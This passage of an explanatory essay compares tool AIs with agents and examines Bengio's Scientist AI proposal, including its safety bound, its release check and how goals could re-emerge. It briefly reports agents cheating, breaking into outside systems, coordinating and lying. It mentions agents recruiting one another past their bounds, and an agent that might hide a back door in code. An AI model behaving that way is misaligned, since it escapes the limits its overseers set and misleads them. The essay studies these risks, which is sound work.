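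Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because learning involves choices. A system can learn faster if it decides which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by restricting itself to giving answers, so with enough data it should never do worse than the tool.

### Many bounded services

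Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed another alternative. It argued that a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, could provide everything people might want from a superintelligent agent. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. In the migration, one service could match the old columns to the new ones, another could convert the dates, and a third could compare the two databases, and none of them would need to have the goal of finishing the migration.

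Drexler didn't claim that nobody would build agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated."

### What developers actually built

Karnofsky was right about the first broadly competent systems. The chatbots of 2020 to 2024 mostly produced text for a user to read and then use or discard. Yudkowsky had listed several parts of a tool AI that nobody knew how to build, including the ability to understand what the user wants. Language models turned out to do this rather well in ordinary conversation, without anyone writing down a formula for it. They also explain their answers fluently, though these explanations may not give the real reasons.

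But language models did not remain just tools for long. AutoGPT appeared within weeks of GPT-4, and by 2026 companies were selling agents widely. Yudkowsky and Gwern were right that people would turn tools into agents. Gwern's claim that agents would also be more intelligent has held up only in part. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress, but the models it improves got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose.

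Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. Many products split work among separate runs with narrow instructions, but the same general model usually does all the parts, whereas Drexler emphasised specialised systems. The Hugging Face attack also showed a weakness in relying on bounds. Each agent had a limited budget and a single assigned task, but such limits on individual services do little good if the services can recruit one another.

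### An AI that only predicts

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and is meant to have no goals.

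They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when nothing in the evidence favours it. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as possible has no goal in this sense, but it would have one if developers rewarded it twice as much for recognising cats as for recognising dogs.

In the 2025 design, a world model proposes cause-and-effect theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) specifies how to train and use such a predictor.

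1. **Label the sources.** Software rewrites most text as a record that somebody said something. If a log contains "backup complete", the dataset says that the backup program reported this at a certain time. Plain factual form is for direct measurements, proofs and executed computations, and for hypotheses that the predictor has to assess.
2. **Infer the hidden facts.** For each such record, the predictor must also consider whether the claim is true. It therefore has to estimate whether the backup really finished, as well as learn what backup programs tend to report.
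3. **Fit a fixed dataset.** The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement is true given the starting assumptions and all the data. Nothing that happens after the predictor's answers reach users affects its score.
4. **Check each answer before release.** Separate software asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

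The third step is the main difference from ordinary agent training. In the migration, reinforcement learning would reward a model when the records arrived. The predictor would instead learn to estimate the chance that a given command leaves the records intact, and would get no reward if someone ran the command. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

One of their examples shows what consequence invariance is supposed to rule out. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the predictor's published forecasts influence its direction. A fully consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it could not pull the marker towards +5 without pulling it equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards zero, because doing so treats both directions alike. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation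 has.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Training never reaches the ideal predictor exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance of getting a dangerous one by accident. Their main theorem is:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is calculated by sorting all possible predictors, as they are before training, into groups with about the same training error, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is 10⁻²⁰ and C is a trillion, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 100 million. If C is 10²⁰, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

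They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each miss had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they give this figure only for a sense of scale. The figure is far too low if one fault can cause all the mistakes. If one predictor in a million has learned that friendly messages are always safe, R could be around one in a million.

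They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but they can't calculate C or R for a real system. The theorem follows by simple algebra from the assumption that C has a finite limit, so the safety case depends mostly on the arguments that C and R are small.

Many answers that each look harmless can also add up to a large risk. The release check measures changes in the probability of harm in log-odds, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as about 0.7. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per answer, and the system releases 100 answers that each add 0.05. If the effects accumulate, the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%, although every answer passed. The paper acknowledges this problem and says a real deployment would need a limit on the total.

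### Where goals could come back

The simplest way for a predictor to become agentic is for someone to use it as part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and include the results in the next question. A scaffold turns a language model into an agent in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk and suggest using a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but that doesn't help if the user controls the software and removes the check.

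A tool could also recommend using an agent without any goal of its own. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it run the project.

Predictions can also affect what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail or survive may help bring about that outcome. If either forecast would come true once published, accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues want the surrounding software to make such choices by written rules that people can audit, so that a hidden preference in the predictor can't decide them. They also propose asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, although its answer may be wrong once people do see it.

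They answer the worry about hidden agendas by arguing that extra instructions make a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its initial probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start, but fitting the data 1,024 times better would make up the difference. They say this threat needs more research.

People could also reintroduce selection for consequences between training runs. The 2026 requirements forbid choosing a predictor because of what happened after its release, but a company that sold predictors would find this rule hard to follow. If customers disliked version 3 for its unwelcome forecasts, the company would have a strong reason to make version 4 more agreeable. This failure seems more likely than a predictor becoming an agent by chance, because it requires only ordinary business decisions.

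Nobody has a finished Scientist AI to test yet. The July paper has no completed algorithm for labelling sources, leaves the testing of key assumptions to future work, and doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most approaches of this kind depart significantly from the standard recipe for leading models, so the recipe's success won't automatically carry over to them.

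### The planning overhang

Even if a predictor never acquires goals, it could make someone else's agent more dangerous, because an agent that can consult an excellent planner doesn't have to plan well itself. Early agents could therefore plan better than people once expected, when they assumed agents would start out poor at both planning and acting and improve slowly at both. This is the "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it.

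Suppose an agent succeeds when it has a good plan and carries it out, and that the two are independent. If developers raise its chance of carrying out a plan from 10% to 90% within a year, the increase in its success rate depends on how often its plans are good.

| Chance that the plan is good | Success before | Success a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 27% |
| 90% | 9% | 81% |

Some people conclude that developers should build agents sooner and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first agents with influence are less capable. On this view, even some safety research could backfire. If a technique helps language models make fewer errors and plan as well as humans, it does little for people, who can already plan that well, but a lot for an agent that can't plan on its own.

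The argument seems right that plans can be transferred, but whether agents arrive abruptly depends on how quickly developers can add the ability to carry them out. AutoGPT had access to GPT-4's plans in 2023 and still seldom finished anything. Agents then took about three years to progress from such failures to completing tasks that take a person a working week. That is fast, but people had time to see agents cheat, break into outside systems and cooperate in ways nobody intended.

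During a period of weak agency, people can also use the same planning and research help before agents can use it well. Karnofsky hoped for this, and Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to investigate whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. They would trust its answers more than those of an agent, which might suggest code with a hidden back door. The same predictor could then check agents' actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a predictor that first estimates the consequences. The 2025 plan adds that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. So holding back good predictors to avoid an overhang could also deprive people of one of the better ways to supervise agents.

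### What people pay for

Customers often want results rather than advice. In Gwern's example, people want to get to their destination without driving more than they want good directions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly attributes companies' interest in agents to user demand and business sense.

The consumer market in late 2026 fits this well. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had extended them from its more expensive plans to subscribers who pay $20 a month. CNA reported in October that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within about six weeks. This suggests that many people are willing to try software that acts for them, though the figure is a company's count of accounts and doesn't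 measure how much people let the agent do.

For some work, though, advice is enough. Gwern's point about slow humans applies only where the human causes most of the delay. If a laboratory experiment takes 60 days and a scientist needs one day to decide whether to run it, removing the scientist saves less than 2% of the time. A good prediction of the result could save all 60 days. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) tests whether language models can make such predictions in the natural sciences. Drug discovery already uses specialised predictors, such as Boltz-2 and a newer tool from the company Isomorphic (Callaway, 2026). Forecasting, giving medical second opinions and reviewing an agent's proposed actions also depend mainly on getting the answer right.

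High-speed trading, driving and long software projects involve so many small decisions that waiting for a person to approve each one would take up most of the time. A predictor that checks an agent's actions automatically could remove some of this delay, but a company using one would still be running an agent, and the agent's safety would depend on the predictor's checks.

### Three kinds of delay

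People can lack capable agents for a while for quite different reasons, and each delay ends in its own way.

| Kind of delay | Why there are few agents | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers don't know how to make them work | A better model or training method |
| Commercial | They work, but cost too much or make too many expensive mistakes | Lower prices and fewer errors |
| Chosen | They would be profitable, but people hold back | A change of mind, or a developer who won't join in |

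Early chatbots were weakly agentic mostly because the technology for useful agents wasn't ready, so they are poor evidence that companies can resist building agents once agents are useful. Some industries are still slow to adopt agents, and Gwern notes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can cause such delays. These delays tend to shrink as agents improve.

Weak agency could become a lasting policy rather than a stage only if people chose to delay building more strongly agentic AI. Byrnes listed such a delay as one of the ways out. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes this year's incidents to the way companies train their models, and argues that effective governance and a different training framework could correct it. His claim that people could do this is compatible with strong pressure against doing it.

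Restraint by individual companies would be fragile. If ten developers could each build a powerful agent, and each had a 95% chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60% over one year and about 8% over five. This calculation assumes that their choices are independent, which they wouldn't be, and a treaty with inspections could make each developer much more likely to hold back. But Bengio and colleagues think that regulations and treaties can't remove the risk entirely, and that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one.
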